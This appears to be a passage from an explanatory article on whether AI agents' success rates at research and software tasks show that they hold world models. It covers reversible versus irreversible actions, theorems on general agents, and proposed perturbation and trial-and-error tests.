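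Software work is often close to the first case, because an agent can run the tests, read the error message and restore the previous version of a file. Other research work, such as choosing the settings for an experiment that runs for days, is closer to the second. Success at that kind of work is much better evidence that the agent can predict some consequences of its actions. Even then, the agent might pick the option that usually works without being able to predict what the others would do.

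OpenAI's figures also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring involves a lot of observation, which would fit this account, but the two also differ in many other ways.

The theorems showing that a general agent must contain a world model don't settle whether language models contain one. They assume that an agent comes close to the best possible performance on every goal up to a certain depth, including goals such as succeeding at most eight times out of ten. Undoing a mistake doesn't help with a goal like that, because the failed attempt still counts. In most research tasks, a failed attempt doesn't affect the finished program. A 46% success rate also can't be converted into the failure rate in the theorems, which is relative to the best possible agent, because nobody knows how often that agent would succeed.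 Staff also choose which tasks to give to agents, and those tasks are far from covering all possible goals.

This means that a success rate can't show how much of a world model the agents have, not that they lack one. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that two agents with the same score can fail for different reasons, and propose disturbing an agent in the middle of a task. For example, a tester could insert different kinds of error into the results that the agent's tools return and see whether it changes its plan to suit each one. An agent that repeats the same command whatever the error isn't working from an expectation of what the command does. Upreti and colleagues haven't yet run these tests.

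A similar experiment could measure how much an agent relies on trial and error. Testers could give it the same tasks with fewer chances to run the code, or with no way to restore a file. If it still succeeded nearly as often, it must have predicted which actions would work.
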